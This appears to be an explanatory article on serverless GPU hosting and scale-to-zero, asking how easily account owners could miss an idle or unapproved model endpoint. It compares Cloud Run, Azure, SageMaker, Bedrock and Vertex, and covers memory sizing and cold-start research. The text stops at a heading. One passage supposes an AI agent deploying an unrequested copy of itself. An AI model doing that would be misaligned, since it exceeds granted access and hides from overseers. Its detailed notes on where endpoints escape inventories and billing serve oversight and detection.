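# Serverless GPU Endpoints and Scale-to-Zero: How Visible Is a Hosted Model?

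## What is a serverless GPU endpoint, and why might a model on one go unnoticed?

A serverless GPU endpoint is a network address for a machine-learning model that a cloud provider runs on demand. When a request arrives, the provider starts a machine with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models. When requests stop, the provider shuts the machine down, which frees the GPU for other customers. The customer supplies the model and pays for the time the GPU runs, but doesn't manage a server. Google's Cloud Run and Microsoft's Azure Container Apps both offer this service, and both also host ordinary web software that doesn't need a GPU.

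In serverless computing, which predates large language models, the customer supplies code and the platform runs it when requests come in, adding copies as the load grows and removing them as it falls, down to zero. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, explain why this suits language models in particular. GPUs are the most expensive and scarcest equipment in a datacentre, and most models on such platforms receive requests rarely, or in bursts with long gaps between them. For example, a law firm's own model for reading leases may work for an hour on Monday and not again until Thursday, and few firms want to rent a GPU for the days in between.

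A model hosted this way has no running server for much of its life and may cost little. The owner of the cloud account would probably notice a GPU server that ran day and night, but could miss this kind of model, depending on which records they check.

### One request, from caller to model and back

Someone must deploy a model before anyone can send it a request. This requires the model weights and a container image. The weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. The container image is a package that holds the serving program and the libraries it needs, so a new machine can start the program without installing anything else. The weights can be stored in the image or separately. Microsoft's *Using serverless GPUs in Azure Container Apps* recommends separate storage for files as large as a language model because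 the container then starts faster.

The person deploying the model then sends the provider a definition that specifies the image, the type of GPU, and the maximum number of copies to run at once. The provider sets up an inference endpoint, a network address that passes requests to the hosted model and returns its answers. Google Cloud Run, for example, gives each service its own HTTPS address.

Now a colleague's program sends a question to that address. The platform looks for a replica, which is one running copy of the model server with its GPU. (Google's documentation uses "instance" for this, and Kim and colleagues use "worker".) If a replica is running, the platform passes the question to it. What happens next depends on the serving program. Kim and colleagues describe two processes in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The front-end receives the text and splits it into tokens,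 the word fragments that the model handles as numbers, and the engine core controls the GPU and runs the model. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the answer returns to the caller by the same route. When a replica is already running, this process differs little from a call to any other web service.

### The same endpoint an hour later

If no further requests arrive, the platform waits for a set period, called the idle window, and then stops the last replica. Google Cloud may keep an idle GPU replica on Cloud Run for up to ten minutes, and Microsoft's *Set scaling rules in Azure Container Apps* lists a default of 300 seconds. The endpoint then has no replicas, but its definition stays in place. Engineers call this scale to zero. Both companies make it the default, so a customer who wants a replica running all the time has to request and pay for it.

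An hour after the last request, no process is running and no GPU is assigned to the endpoint. On Cloud Run, anything the server wrote to its own file system was lost when the replica shut down. The endpoint's address, definition, image and stored weights still exist.

If the colleague's program now sends a second question, it has to wait for a cold start, the time a stopped endpoint takes to get a GPU, load the weights and become ready. On Cloud Run, only a request can start a service that has scaled to zero. Google Cloud queues that request while the service starts, for up to 3.5 times the service's average start-up time or ten seconds, whichever is longer.

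The length of the wait depends on which steps are counted. Google Cloud's *GPU support for services* gives a start time of about five seconds for a replica with its GPU and drivers, but this doesn't include loading the model. Kim and colleagues timed the whole sequence for six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on a server that had never run them, and found that it took 57 to 85 seconds. One 7-billion-parameter model took 74.3 seconds, of which only 6.9 were spent loading weights and 24.4 compiling the model for the GPU. Most of the rest was spent starting processes, importing software and working out how much GPU memory to set aside.

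This does not fit well with the usual explanation. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) also give tens of seconds to minutes in *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of the field, but they attribute the delay to transferring many gigabytes of weights and execution state. The measurements by Kim and colleagues are the better evidence for the set-up they tested, where the weights were stored on a fast local disk. A service that fetches weights over a network could well spend a larger share of the time loading them. Very large models take longer in any case. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ModelLess*, a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, that a model spread across eight GPUs takes over four minutes, or about four seconds if the machine keeps the weights in its ordinary memory while the GPUs do other work.

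### How a rented virtual machine differs

The older way to host a model is to rent a virtual machine, a computer defined in software that the customer runs much like a physical one. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, AWS charges for every second the machine runs, with a minimum of one minute, even if it sits idle and nobody connects to it. A forgotten GPU machine therefore shows up as a charge on every invoice.

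A serverless endpoint generally costs nothing at rest, whereas a virtual machine runs up charges until someone stops or deletes it. On AWS, a customer who stops a virtual machine pays only for the attached disk storage and can start the machine again at any time. A stopped virtual machine is therefore also a definition without a computer behind it. The more important difference is what starts the hardware again.

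| | What exists | What the customer pays for | What starts it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine, running | Machine and disk | Every second, busy or idle | – |
| Virtual machine, stopped | Definition and disk | Disk storage | An instruction to start the machine |
| Serverless endpoint, in use | Definition, image, weights, replica with GPU | Replica time, and any storage | – |
| Serverless endpoint, at zero | Definition, image, weights | Any storage, but no compute | A request to its address |

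Cloud engineers have two terms for the last column, "control plane" and "data plane". AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces them to network routers, where one part moves packets and another distributes the rules for moving them. In a cloud, the control plane is the set of interfaces customers use to create, change, delete and list resources, for example to launch a virtual machine. The data plane is the set of interfaces for using existing resources, for example to send a question to a model.

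Starting a stopped virtual machine requires a control-plane action every time. A serverless endpoint requires one only at deployment, after which an ordinary data-plane request can start a GPU. An owner who watches only for machine launches therefore has one event to catch, the deployment, and may not be watching for that type of event. But the endpoint's definition remains even when no GPU is running, so the owner can still find it by using the control plane to list endpoints rather than machines.

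A quota is the provider's cap on how much of a resource a project or account may use. It limits the size of any deployment, approved or not, but customers do not always have to request quota before deploying. When a project first deploys a GPU service in a region, Google Cloud automatically grants it three GPUs and requires a request for more. Microsoft enables GPU quota by default for pay-as-you-go customers and those with enterprise agreements; other customers must request it from support staff.

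### Three claims about visibility

The worry that a serverless model is hard to see runs together at least three claims:

1. An idle model is missing from the account's inventories.
2. A rarely used model is lost in the bill.
3. Rules written for launching virtual machines do not apply to it.

An endpoint could be missing from the list an administrator checks each morning and still stand out in the monthly bill, or the reverse, so each kind of visibility needs its own evidence.

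Whether an endpoint at zero appears in an inventory depends on what "inventory" means. An instance list shows only the virtual machines running now, so it shows none for an endpoint at zero. A resource inventory records all defined cloud resources, whether or not anything is running, so it can still include the endpoint, which remains defined. Whether it does depends on the inventory product and the kind of endpoint.

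Microsoft makes no usage charge for an app scaled to zero. Google Cloud charges for the GPU over the whole life of the replica, including the idle window, so use costs more than the length of the answers would suggest. A model that receives one question a day, with a start of about a minute and a full ten-minute idle window, would use about eleven minutes of GPU time a day, under 1% of what a machine left on all day would use. The charge is small, but it appears as a billing line, which is one priced item such as seconds of a given GPU in a given region. A new line like this should be conspicuous in an account that has never used a GPU, however low the figure, but it may be hard to notice in the total if the account already spends heavily on the same GPU in the same region. The claim that a model could go unnoticed looks much more plausible in that second kind of account.

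The claim about rules rests on how permissions work. An organisation that wants to control its GPU spending may restrict who can launch virtual machines and of what type. But to deploy a ready-made image on Cloud Run, a person needs the Cloud Run Developer and Service Account User roles, neither of which is a role for Compute Engine, Google's virtual-machine service. Removing someone's right to launch virtual machines would therefore leave both roles in place. An administrator must still grant these roles and can refuse, and someone with a separate permission must first enable the Cloud Run interface for the project. So if the claim holds for a given organisation, it is because nobody there has written a rule covering Cloud Run, and the claim gives no reason to think such a rule would fail.

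### Three ways an unapproved endpoint arises

An unapproved endpoint is an inference endpoint that the account's owner has not authorised or does not know about. An employee, an intruder or an AI agent can set one up.

An employee with every right to use the account may deploy a model for a trial, neglect to record it, and move to another project. This is an ordinary lapse in paperwork, and unused models are common enough on large platforms. Shi and colleagues examined about 1,000 little-used services on a production platform, each with at most one request every twenty seconds on a reference day and at most ten GPUs. Together these services held about 4,000 GPUs, of which about 3,000 belonged to services that received only automatic health checks, and no real requests, in both weeks observed.

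The platform deliberately kept the services on those 3,000 GPUs deployed for later tests and in case it had to return to an earlier version, so the figure is not a count of unapproved models. The services held their GPUs instead of scaling to zero. The researchers chose these services for low use, so the proportion can't be generalized to other fleets. The figures do suggest that disuse is a poor sign of wrongdoing. An owner who searches an account for idle endpoints should expect to find many with ordinary explanations.

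An intruder instead gets an endpoint by using stolen credentials, meaning a password or access key that belongs to someone with permission to deploy. The account owner is billed for the GPU the intruder uses. The commands appear to the provider's systems to come from a valid user, so they pass any check that only tests whether the user had permission.

The remaining route is deployment by an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Companies give agents cloud permissions so that they can, for example, repair a failed deployment. An agent with those permissions might deploy a model that its task did not call for, conceivably a copy of itself if it had access to its own weights. The ability to issue the necessary commands is not evidence that any agent has done this outside a test, and the evidence on that question needs to be examined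 separately.

All three routes leave a definition, an image and a set of weights in the account, so a search that finds one unapproved endpoint has a fair chance of finding another, whatever its origin. Prevention differs more by route. A register of deployed models helps with forgetful employees but will not stop a thief, who has no reason to fill it in. Protecting credentials does nothing about an agent that received its permissions legitimately. Of the three, only the employee is likely to explain the endpoint if the owner emails to ask.

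## Which services can hold a large model and stop its GPUs when idle?

A model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that a service attaches to one replica, whether an employee, an intruder or an AI agent deploys the model. Several cloud services stop their GPUs when requests cease, but the memory they offer per replica ranges from a few gigabytes to more than a thousand. The size of a model therefore largely determines which of these services could host it.

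### How much memory a model needs

A GPU works at full speed only on numbers in its own memory, which is separate from the ordinary memory of the machine around it. The server needs space there for the weights and for the intermediate results it produces while answering:

memory needed = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. Quantization rounds the weights to 8 bits (1 byte) or 4 bits (half a byte) each, which saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, so the size of the weights in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions times the bytes per parameter.

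| Parameters | At 2 bytes each | At 1 byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |

Most of the working memory goes to the key-value cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for every token of a conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache's size per token depends on the model's design. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. One token then takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 131,000 bytes, so 8 GB of free memory holds about 61,000 tokens, shared among all the requests in progress.

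An 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter takes 16 GB, which leaves 8 GB free on a 24 GB Nvidia L4. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 70 GB at 1 byte per parameter and fits on Nvidia's 96 GB RTX PRO 6000, but at 2 bytes it takes 140 GB and doesn't fit. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4 has roughly 1.05 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill more than five of the 96 GB cards, so it is too large for any service that allows only one GPU per replica.

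The formula describes typical use and isn't an absolute limit. A serving program can keep some of the weights in the machine's main memory and copy them to the GPU when needed, but this slows responses considerably. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This reduces calculation but does little to reduce the memory needed, because different tokens use different parameters and the server normally keeps all the weights loaded.

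### The services compared

The size limits below are rough estimates for weights stored at 1 byte per parameter; at 2 bytes, they halve. A dash means the figure is not in the providers' guides discussed in this section.

| Service | Hardware for one replica | Approximate size limit | Default quota | Does compute reach zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Run | One L4 (24 GB) or one RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | 70 billion parameters | Three GPUs at first deployment in a region | Yes, by default |
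| Azure Container Apps | One T4 or one A100 | 30 or 70 billion, depending on the A100's memory | Enabled for enterprise and pay-as-you-go customers, number not stated | Yes, by default |
| SageMaker Serverless Inference | No GPU, at most 6 GB of ordinary memory | 4 billion | 50 endpoints per region | Yes |
| SageMaker real-time endpoint | Machine type chosen by the customer, several GPUs possible | 500 billion | – | Only with inference components |
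| SageMaker asynchronous inference | Machine type chosen by the customer, several GPUs possible | 500 billion | – | Yes |
| Bedrock Custom Model Import | Assigned by AWS | – | – | Probably |
| Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Up to eight H200s (1,128 GB in total), among other machines | 1 trillion | – | Only with Scale To Zero, a preview feature |

### One GPU per replica: Cloud Run and Azure Container Apps

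Google Cloud allows at most one GPU per Cloud Run replica. The 96 GB card requires at least 20 processor cores and 80 GiB of ordinary memory. Google Cloud offers this card in four regions and the L4 in six, one of them by invitation only.

Google automatically grants each project three GPUs of each card type in each region, so a project can use more than three in total without its owner requesting more. The grant covers only services without zonal redundancy, an option that reserves GPU capacity in other parts of the region in case one part fails.

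Cloud Run can't combine cards, so the automatic grant of three GPUs allows three replicas with one card each, not a single replica with 288 GB. The grant therefore affects how many models someone can run, or how many requests one model can handle, but not how large a model can be. Someone with the right roles could still deploy a compressed 70-billion-parameter model without asking Google for more quota.

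Azure Container Apps has a similar limit, since each GPU replica gets exactly one whole card. The card is either an Nvidia T4, available in 17 regions, or the more powerful A100, available in eight of those. Microsoft's guide doesn't state how much memory the cards have, but Nvidia makes the T4 with 16 GB and the A100 with 40 GB or 80 GB. An 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter would fill the T4, leaving no working memory, but at 1 byte it would fit easily. A 70-billion-parameter model at 1 byte fits only the 80 GB A100, with 10 GB to spare.

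Microsoft's default quota for pay-as-you-go and enterprise customers covers both cards. But in a note near the beginning of the same guide, Microsoft tells all readers that they must request GPU quota. The note is probably meant only for other customers, though Microsoft doesn't say so. Neither statement includes a number of GPUs. Administrators should check the quota for their own subscription, since it may not be zero even if nobody has requested any.

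Deployment doesn't always require much skill. Microsoft has a preview feature that lets customers deploy some models from Foundry, its model catalogue, to these GPUs without building a container image.

### SageMaker: the "serverless" option has no GPUs

SageMaker AI is AWS's service for training and hosting machine-learning models. One of its hosting options, SageMaker Serverless Inference, scales to zero. Unlike Cloud Run, it doesn't support GPUs, and customers can choose at most 6 GB of memory, according to AWS's *Deploy models with Amazon SageMaker Serverless Inference*.

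AWS advises customers to choose at least as much memory as the model's size. A 3-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter would take all 6 GB and leave nothing for the serving program. The largest practical model is perhaps 2 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 4 billion at 1 byte. It would run on CPUs, which are much slower than GPUs for this work. AWS also limits disk space to 5 GB and the container image to 10 GB.

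The quotas leave room for many small models but don't make it possible to host a larger one. An account can have 50 serverless endpoints in a region, which seems generous by comparison, and together they can handle 500 or 1,000 requests at once, depending on the region. A single endpoint can handle at most 200.

An owner can thus rule out a large language model on a serverless endpoint, but only while the endpoint stays serverless. AWS lets customers convert a serverless endpoint to a real-time one, which can have GPUs, but not back. An owner who has dismissed a serverless endpoint as too small to matter should still check later changes to its configuration.

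#### Real-time endpoints with inference components

A real-time endpoint runs on virtual machines that SageMaker manages. The customer chooses the machine type, and some types have GPUs. According to AWS's *Scale an endpoint to zero instances*, such an endpoint can scale to zero machines only if it hosts its models as inference components. An inference component combines a model with the share of the endpoint's hardware it needs, so that SageMaker can add or remove copies of the model separately from the machines they run on.

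This doesn't happen by default. The customer has to allow a minimum of zero machines. For the endpoint to restart automatically, they must also create a scaling policy and an alarm that responds to requests, both of which an owner can find in the account. Callers get errors while a machine starts, which makes this less convenient than Cloud Run.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether real-time endpoints can scale to zero. *Supported features*, a table comparing the SageMaker hosting options, marks scale to zero as available for asynchronous and serverless inference but not for real-time inference. The guide to scaling to zero is better evidence, since it gives the conditions and full procedure for scaling a real-time endpoint to zero. The table probably describes real-time endpoints without inference components, or AWS wrote it before the feature existed. An owner who relied on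 the table alone would wrongly conclude that every real-time endpoint has a machine running.

Real-time endpoints can hold far larger models than Cloud Run can. AWS limits models to 500 GB, which is 500 billion parameters at 1 byte per parameter, and allows up to 60 minutes for downloading and loading. A 500 GB model has to run across several GPUs, because none of the GPUs discussed here has nearly that much memory. AWS supports this and calls it "model parallel serving".

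An endpoint's GPU type can also change from one start to the next. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI Now Supports Capacity-Aware Inference with Automatic Instance Fallback* (2026), customers have been able since May 2026 to list machine types for an endpoint in order of preference, and SageMaker uses the next type when AWS has run out of the preferred one. This also works for endpoints that scale to zero. Because the types differ in GPU memory, customers can attach a different version of the model to each. A rule that restricts GPU hosting on SageMaker should therefore cover every type listed in an endpoint's definition, not only the type it used last. AWS reports the number of machines and the GPU use separately for each type, which helps in applying such a rule.

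#### Asynchronous inference

With asynchronous inference, a caller submits a job and collects the answer later instead of waiting on an open connection. AWS intends it for large inputs that take a long time to process. It accepts inputs of up to 1 GB and allows just under an hour per request, compared with 6 MB and 60 seconds for real-time inference. It supports GPUs and scales to zero, and the limit of 500 GB per model also applies.

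The delay would annoy someone who wanted a conversation, but it matters little for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, such as summarising a folder of documents overnight. Asynchronous inference is therefore probably the most natural way to run a large, rarely used model on SageMaker, and it should be on any list of endpoint types that an owner reviews. SageMaker's remaining option, batch transform, runs offline jobs and leaves no endpoint waiting for requests.

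### Bedrock: AWS chooses the hardware

Amazon Bedrock is a separate AWS service through which customers use models without managing machines. Most use models that AWS already offers, but Custom Model Import lets them use their own weights. The customer doesn't select a GPU. At import, AWS works out how many Custom Model Units one copy of the model needs. AWS's *Calculate the cost of running a custom model* defines this unit only as an abstract measure of the hardware needed to host a copy.

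Bedrock then raises or lowers the number of running copies as demand changes. AWS charges in short blocks of time, starting from the first successful request, so a model with no requests probably has no running copy. The cost guide doesn't say this outright.

The customer never specifies a machine type, so a company rule that allows or forbids particular GPU machines would probably have no effect here. The rule would have to cover importing the model itself. An owner can roughly estimate an imported model's size from the number of units per copy, which AWS shows on the model's details page.

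### Google's Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI

Google Cloud's second way to host a model is Agent Platform Inference, formerly called Vertex AI Inference. Google made Vertex AI part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It still uses the old name in some guides and software, so an administrator searching for only one name may miss material under the other.

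Google Cloud requires an endpoint to keep at least one replica at all times unless the customer opts into a feature called Scale To Zero, according to *Scale inference nodes by using autoscaling*. The feature works with only one model per endpoint, excludes shared public endpoints, and requires all of a replica's GPUs to be in one machine. Google Cloud removes a model from its endpoint after more than 30 days at zero replicas.

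Google Cloud's Scale To Zero is most likely still a preview, the company's term for a feature it offers before general release. Google Cloud gave it that label in March 2026. By July, in a post about models from Thinking Machines Lab, it was advertising the feature as a way to cut costs, with no mention of a preview. But the Google Cloud release notes from mid-August 2026 onwards list no general release, and customers still have to use the beta version of the programming interface to switch the feature on. The label makes little difference to an account's owner, who can already use the feature.

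The hardware is much more varied than on Cloud Run. Google Cloud lists machines with up to eight L4s, eight RTX PRO 6000s, eight 80 GB H100s or eight 141 GB H200s, and one with sixteen 40 GB A100s. The eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, nearly twelve times as much as the largest card on Cloud Run. The A4X machines on the list can't scale to zero, because Google Cloud sells them by the rack and requires at least 18 replicas.

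It is unclear how this platform counts GPU quota. In its scaling guide, Google Cloud bases quota on the hardware a deployed model is using at the time, but *DedicatedResources*, its reference page for the same settings, multiplies the GPUs per replica by the maximum number of replicas the customer has allowed. An endpoint at zero would take up quota only under the second method, and unexplained quota use would then be a sign of it. Until Google resolves the conflict, low quota use is poor evidence that no such endpoint exists, so an owner looking for idle models should list the endpoints directly.

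### Specialist hosts

Koyeb, one of the smaller companies that rent out GPUs for hosted models, introduced scale to zero for both GPU and ordinary workloads as a public preview in December 2024. It promoted the feature for AI models that answer requests in real time and for irregular traffic (Koyeb, 2024). Customers turn it on by setting the minimum number of replicas to zero. Koyeb then stops a service after a few minutes without requests and marks it "Sleeping", so anyone with access to the Koyeb account can see that the service exists but isn't running.

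An employee who uses a host like this does so through a separate account, so the company's AWS, Azure or Google Cloud records will not list the endpoint. An administrator can look for evidence in other records, such as expense claims, payments to the host, and logs of the company's network traffic to the endpoint's address. An intruder who steals credentials for a large cloud account has less reason to use a specialist host, since the aim is usually to make the account's owner pay for the GPU.

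### Which models the concern covers

The concern applies most clearly to models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Cloud Run can hold one of these on a single card, scales it to zero by default, and grants enough quota automatically. Azure Container Apps comes close if the customer has the default quota and the A100s are the 80 GB version. Quantization to half a byte per parameter extends the range somewhat, because the weights of a 120-billion-parameter model then take 60 GB and fit on a 96 GB card.

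Larger models generally need several GPUs per replica. SageMaker's real-time and asynchronous endpoints allow this, as does Google's Agent Platform. Bedrock may also use several GPUs per replica, but AWS decides how many.

The defaults also differ for these larger models. On a SageMaker real-time endpoint or on Agent Platform, someone has to choose scale to zero. An employee who accepts the default settings and then forgets the model leaves its GPUs running, and the cost will probably draw attention. An intruder or an AI agent might change the defaults, so these settings mainly protect against forgetfulness. On both services, an owner can check the minimum number of machines or replicas in the configuration.

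Few services can hold a trillion-parameter model and stop its GPUs when idle. At 2 bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs 2,100 GB, far more than Google's eight H200s hold, and Scale To Zero doesn't work across several machines. At 1 byte, the weights take 1,050 GB, which leaves only 78 GB, about 7% of the H200s' total, for working memory. At half a byte, they take 525 GB, which fits on eight H100s with 115 GB to spare but is slightly over AWS's 500 GB limit.

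A model this large may also be hard to restart. Google Cloud warns that some types of machine may be unavailable when a model that has scaled to zero needs to restart, unless the customer has reserved capacity. The risk is probably greatest for machines with eight of the most sought-after GPUs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for a stolen copy.

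## What remains when no GPU is running, and what happens when the model wakes?

An endpoint at zero replicas has no GPU, but the parts the platform needs to rebuild the model server still exist, mostly in the owner's account. The next request triggers the rebuild, which takes from a few seconds to several minutes.

### What stays behind

Five kinds of object typically outlast the last replica:

- The endpoint's definition specifies the image, the type of GPU and the limits on scaling. On Cloud Run, every change to it creates a new revision of the service, and the console shows the GPU setting for each revision.
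- The container image sits in a registry, and the definition contains its address.
- The weights are in the image, in a storage bucket, or in a copy that the provider holds.
- The service identity is the account under which the container acts when it calls other cloud services, for example to read weights from a private bucket.
- Scaling policies and alarms set the conditions for starting and stopping replicas.

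SageMaker leaves the most in place when no GPU is running. For each inference component, AWS has the customer register a scaling target, create two scaling policies and set an alarm. One policy removes copies of the model when demand falls, and the other adds a copy when the alarm goes off. All of these remain after the machines shut down, because the endpoint couldn't restart by itself without them.

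On Bedrock, the customer can still look up the import job and the model's identifier. Bedrock automatically restores an idle model on the next call, so AWS evidently keeps its own copy of the weights. Deleting the original files from a bucket therefore probably doesn't remove the model.

The weights aren't always in the account, however. In Microsoft's Azure Container Apps tutorial, *Deploy AI image generation with serverless GPUs*, the app downloads its model, about 5 GB, when the first request arrives, most likely from a public model library. An owner who searched storage for large files would find no weights for an endpoint like this. The account would still contain the app, along with the container registry, storage account, monitoring resource and GPU-enabled environment that the tutorial's deployment tool creates, because scaling to zero deletes none of them.

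### How long each service waits, and what the first caller gets

| Service | Idle window | What the first caller gets | Documented time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Run | Up to 10 minutes | A wait in a queue | About 5 seconds for the GPU, then model loading |
| Azure Container Apps | 300 seconds by default | A slow answer, or a 502 error | 1–2 minutes for a 5 GB image model |
| SageMaker real-time endpoint | Depends on the customer's scaling policy | Errors | Several minutes |
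| Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | One hour by default | A 429 error | – |
| Bedrock Custom Model Import | Typically an hour | A wait of up to 5 minutes, or an error | Depends on model size and free hardware |

According to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot the ModelNotReadyException error when I use imported models*, Bedrock removes a model's running copy after a period without use, typically an hour, which the cost guide left unclear. That hour is separate from the five-minute windows AWS uses for billing.

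Agent Platform has another timer besides the idle window. After a deployment or a wake-up, Google Cloud by default keeps the model running for an hour before checking whether it has traffic. A single request therefore holds a GPU for at least an hour, or two hours if the idle window starts only after the first. On Cloud Run, the same request would hold the GPU for about ten minutes.

Services also differ in what counts as activity. Cloud Run ignores processor use when it decides whether to stop the last replica, because a processor is never fully idle. It checks only whether the replica is handling a request, so a program working in the background can't keep the replica running. Automatic requests can keep a replica running. Health checks did so on Ant Group's platform, and AWS advises customers who want a Bedrock model to stay loaded to send it regular test requests. An endpoint that never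 scales to zero may therefore have no users.

Agent Platform's 30-day limit is the only documented cap on how long a model can stay at zero. After Google Cloud undeploys a model, a request can no longer wake it, and someone has to deploy it again. The limit undeploys forgotten models but doesn't affect one that receives an occasional request. The feature's documentation mentions removing only the deployment, so the endpoint and the stored model probably remain.

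### A wake-up, step by step

When a request arrives and no replica is running, Cloud Run holds the request while one starts. Agent Platform drops the request and returns a 429 error with a message to try again later, while it starts the model. Bedrock behaves similarly if the model isn't ready in time, but according to AWS's *Invoke your imported model*, the request is retried automatically at growing intervals, so a person using the model may notice only a delay.

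On SageMaker, a failed request triggers the restart. The endpoint records the failure in a metric called NoCapacityInvocationFailures, which sets off an alarm, and the scaling policy then adds a copy of the model. AWS describes this as happening soon after one request that the endpoint can't answer. But its example alarm requires a count greater than one within a minute, so, read literally, a single request wouldn't start the model unless the program sending it retried. Whether or not the model starts, the metric is evidence for the owner that someone tried to use the endpoint while it was scaled to zero.

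The platform next has to find a free GPU, which takes about five seconds on Cloud Run but longer on SageMaker, where a whole virtual machine has to start.

The machine then fetches the container image and starts the serving program. This can take so long that the platform might wrongly treat it as a failure. Google Cloud's sample configuration tests the container once a second and allows 1,800 failed tests, or half an hour, before the startup counts as failed.

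The rest of the work happens inside the serving program. Kim and colleagues break their 74.3-second start down by stage. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, on an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory:

| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | The front-end starts and imports its software libraries | 7.5 |
| Engine set-up | The engine core starts, imports the same libraries again and prepares the GPU | 17.2 |
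| Weight loading | The weights move from disk through main memory to the GPU | 6.9 |
| Compilation | A compiler turns the model's code into programs for this GPU | 24.4 |
| Memory profiling | A trial run shows how much memory is left for the key-value cache | 12.6 |
| Graph capture and first token | vLLM records its GPU operations for quick replay, then begins the answer | 5.7 |

The last figure is the total minus the other figures. The server already had the software installed, so a cloud customer would also have to wait to get a GPU and fetch the image.

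### How long cold starts take

Most studies time the serving program rather than a whole cloud service, and their results depend heavily on the starting conditions. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) measured a startup time of 20.3 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100. This is much faster than anything Kim and colleagues recorded without their own improvements, but the weights were already in main memory, and the study deliberately excluded container start and remote storage. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) loaded models from disk and covered a wider range of sizes.

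| Study | Model | Cold start |
|---|---|---|
| Kabakibo and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, one H100 | 20 seconds |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 14 billion, one RTX A6000 | 57–85 seconds |
| Yuan and colleagues | Under 10 billion | About 50 seconds |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 70 billion | About 160 seconds |
| Yuan and colleagues | Over 400 billion | About 300 seconds |
| Shi and colleagues | GLM-5.2 (373 GB of weights), eight H20s | 244–277 seconds |

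Cold-start time also depends on the software version. When Kabakibo and colleagues started the same 6.7-billion-parameter model under nine successive releases of vLLM, the slowest start took more than four times as long as the fastest. A published cold-start time can therefore be out of date within months.

Researchers disagree about which stage is the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues found that weight loading took 5–11% of startup time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues measured 26 seconds for starting processes, 58 for setting up the model and loading its weights, and 23 for the final preparation, so the middle stage took more than half the total. In *Tangram*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that loading was the longest stage after they applied known shortcuts to the others.

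These results are compatible. Zhu and colleagues also found that loading time grows almost in proportion to model size while the other stages stay roughly constant. Kim and colleagues tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, on a fast local disk and with software designed to load weights quickly, all of which kept loading times short. Loading time depends on the number of bytes rather than the number of parameters. Yuan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-405B takes longer to load than DeepSeek-R1, which has more parameters but stores each in half the space.

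### How the newest systems shorten the wait

Much of a cold start repeats work that some server has already done. In CAIRN, a system by Kim and colleagues, the first server to start a model saves the compiled code and other results in memory that all the servers share. Each server also keeps a container waiting with the software loaded but no model in it. Cold starts fell to between 11 and 21 seconds. But the team had no hardware for sharing memory between real servers, so they imitated it with two virtual machines on one computer.

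InstantInfer overlaps steps that vLLM normally runs one after another and combines many small disk reads into larger ones, making cold starts up to 7.2 times faster. Tangram leaves the weights of recently used models in spare GPU memory. It loaded models up to 6.2 times faster, but the wait for the first token fell by only 23–55%, because the other stages still took time.

Amazon Bedrock, a commercial service, already saves compilation results so that later starts can skip compilation, according to AWS News' *Enhanced performance for Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* (2025). The wait for the first token fell by 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but this figure also reflects other software improvements, so it can't be used as a measurement of cold starts.

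ModelLess, the Ant Group system, is even faster because it keeps the server process alive as well as the weights in main memory. Shi and colleagues used it to wake models of about 32 billion parameters in under a second and GLM-5.2 in about four seconds. This takes a lot of memory, with GLM-5.2 and one smaller model together using about 1.5 TB on a 2 TB machine.

So a sleeping ModelLess server leaves more behind than a Cloud Run service scaled to zero. It uses no GPU, but the platform's operator could still find a live process and a full copy of the weights on the machine.

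### What changes when models wake faster

A slow cold start gives people a reason to leave GPUs running. Shi and colleagues used a simulation to replay a week of real request times from 223 little-used services, which held 1,100 Nvidia H20 GPUs. With a four-minute cold start, the platform could free 7.8% of GPU time while delaying fewer than half of each service's requests and letting no more than 0.5% time out after 90 seconds. Under the same limits, it could free 42.5% with a one-minute start and 47.7% with a five-second start.

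Most of the gain under this standard therefore comes from cutting the wait to about a minute, and smaller models already start that quickly in some tests. Faster starts matter more under a stricter limit on delay. When the average delay had to stay under two seconds, a one-minute start freed only 18.1% of GPU time, while a five-second start freed 46.5%.

If a model wakes quickly, its owner can stop it sooner, so its running time follows its use more closely. A model that gets one question a day, wakes in four seconds and stops after one idle minute would use just over a minute of GPU time a day instead of about eleven. Anyone watching would have less running time to notice, though a busier model would start and stop far more often.

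Someone hosting a model without approval may not mind waiting four minutes for an answer, so they may gain less from faster cold starts than a business with customers does. The larger effect may be that faster starts let more legitimate models scale to zero, which makes an unapproved one stand out less among them.

### Most idle time comes in long stretches

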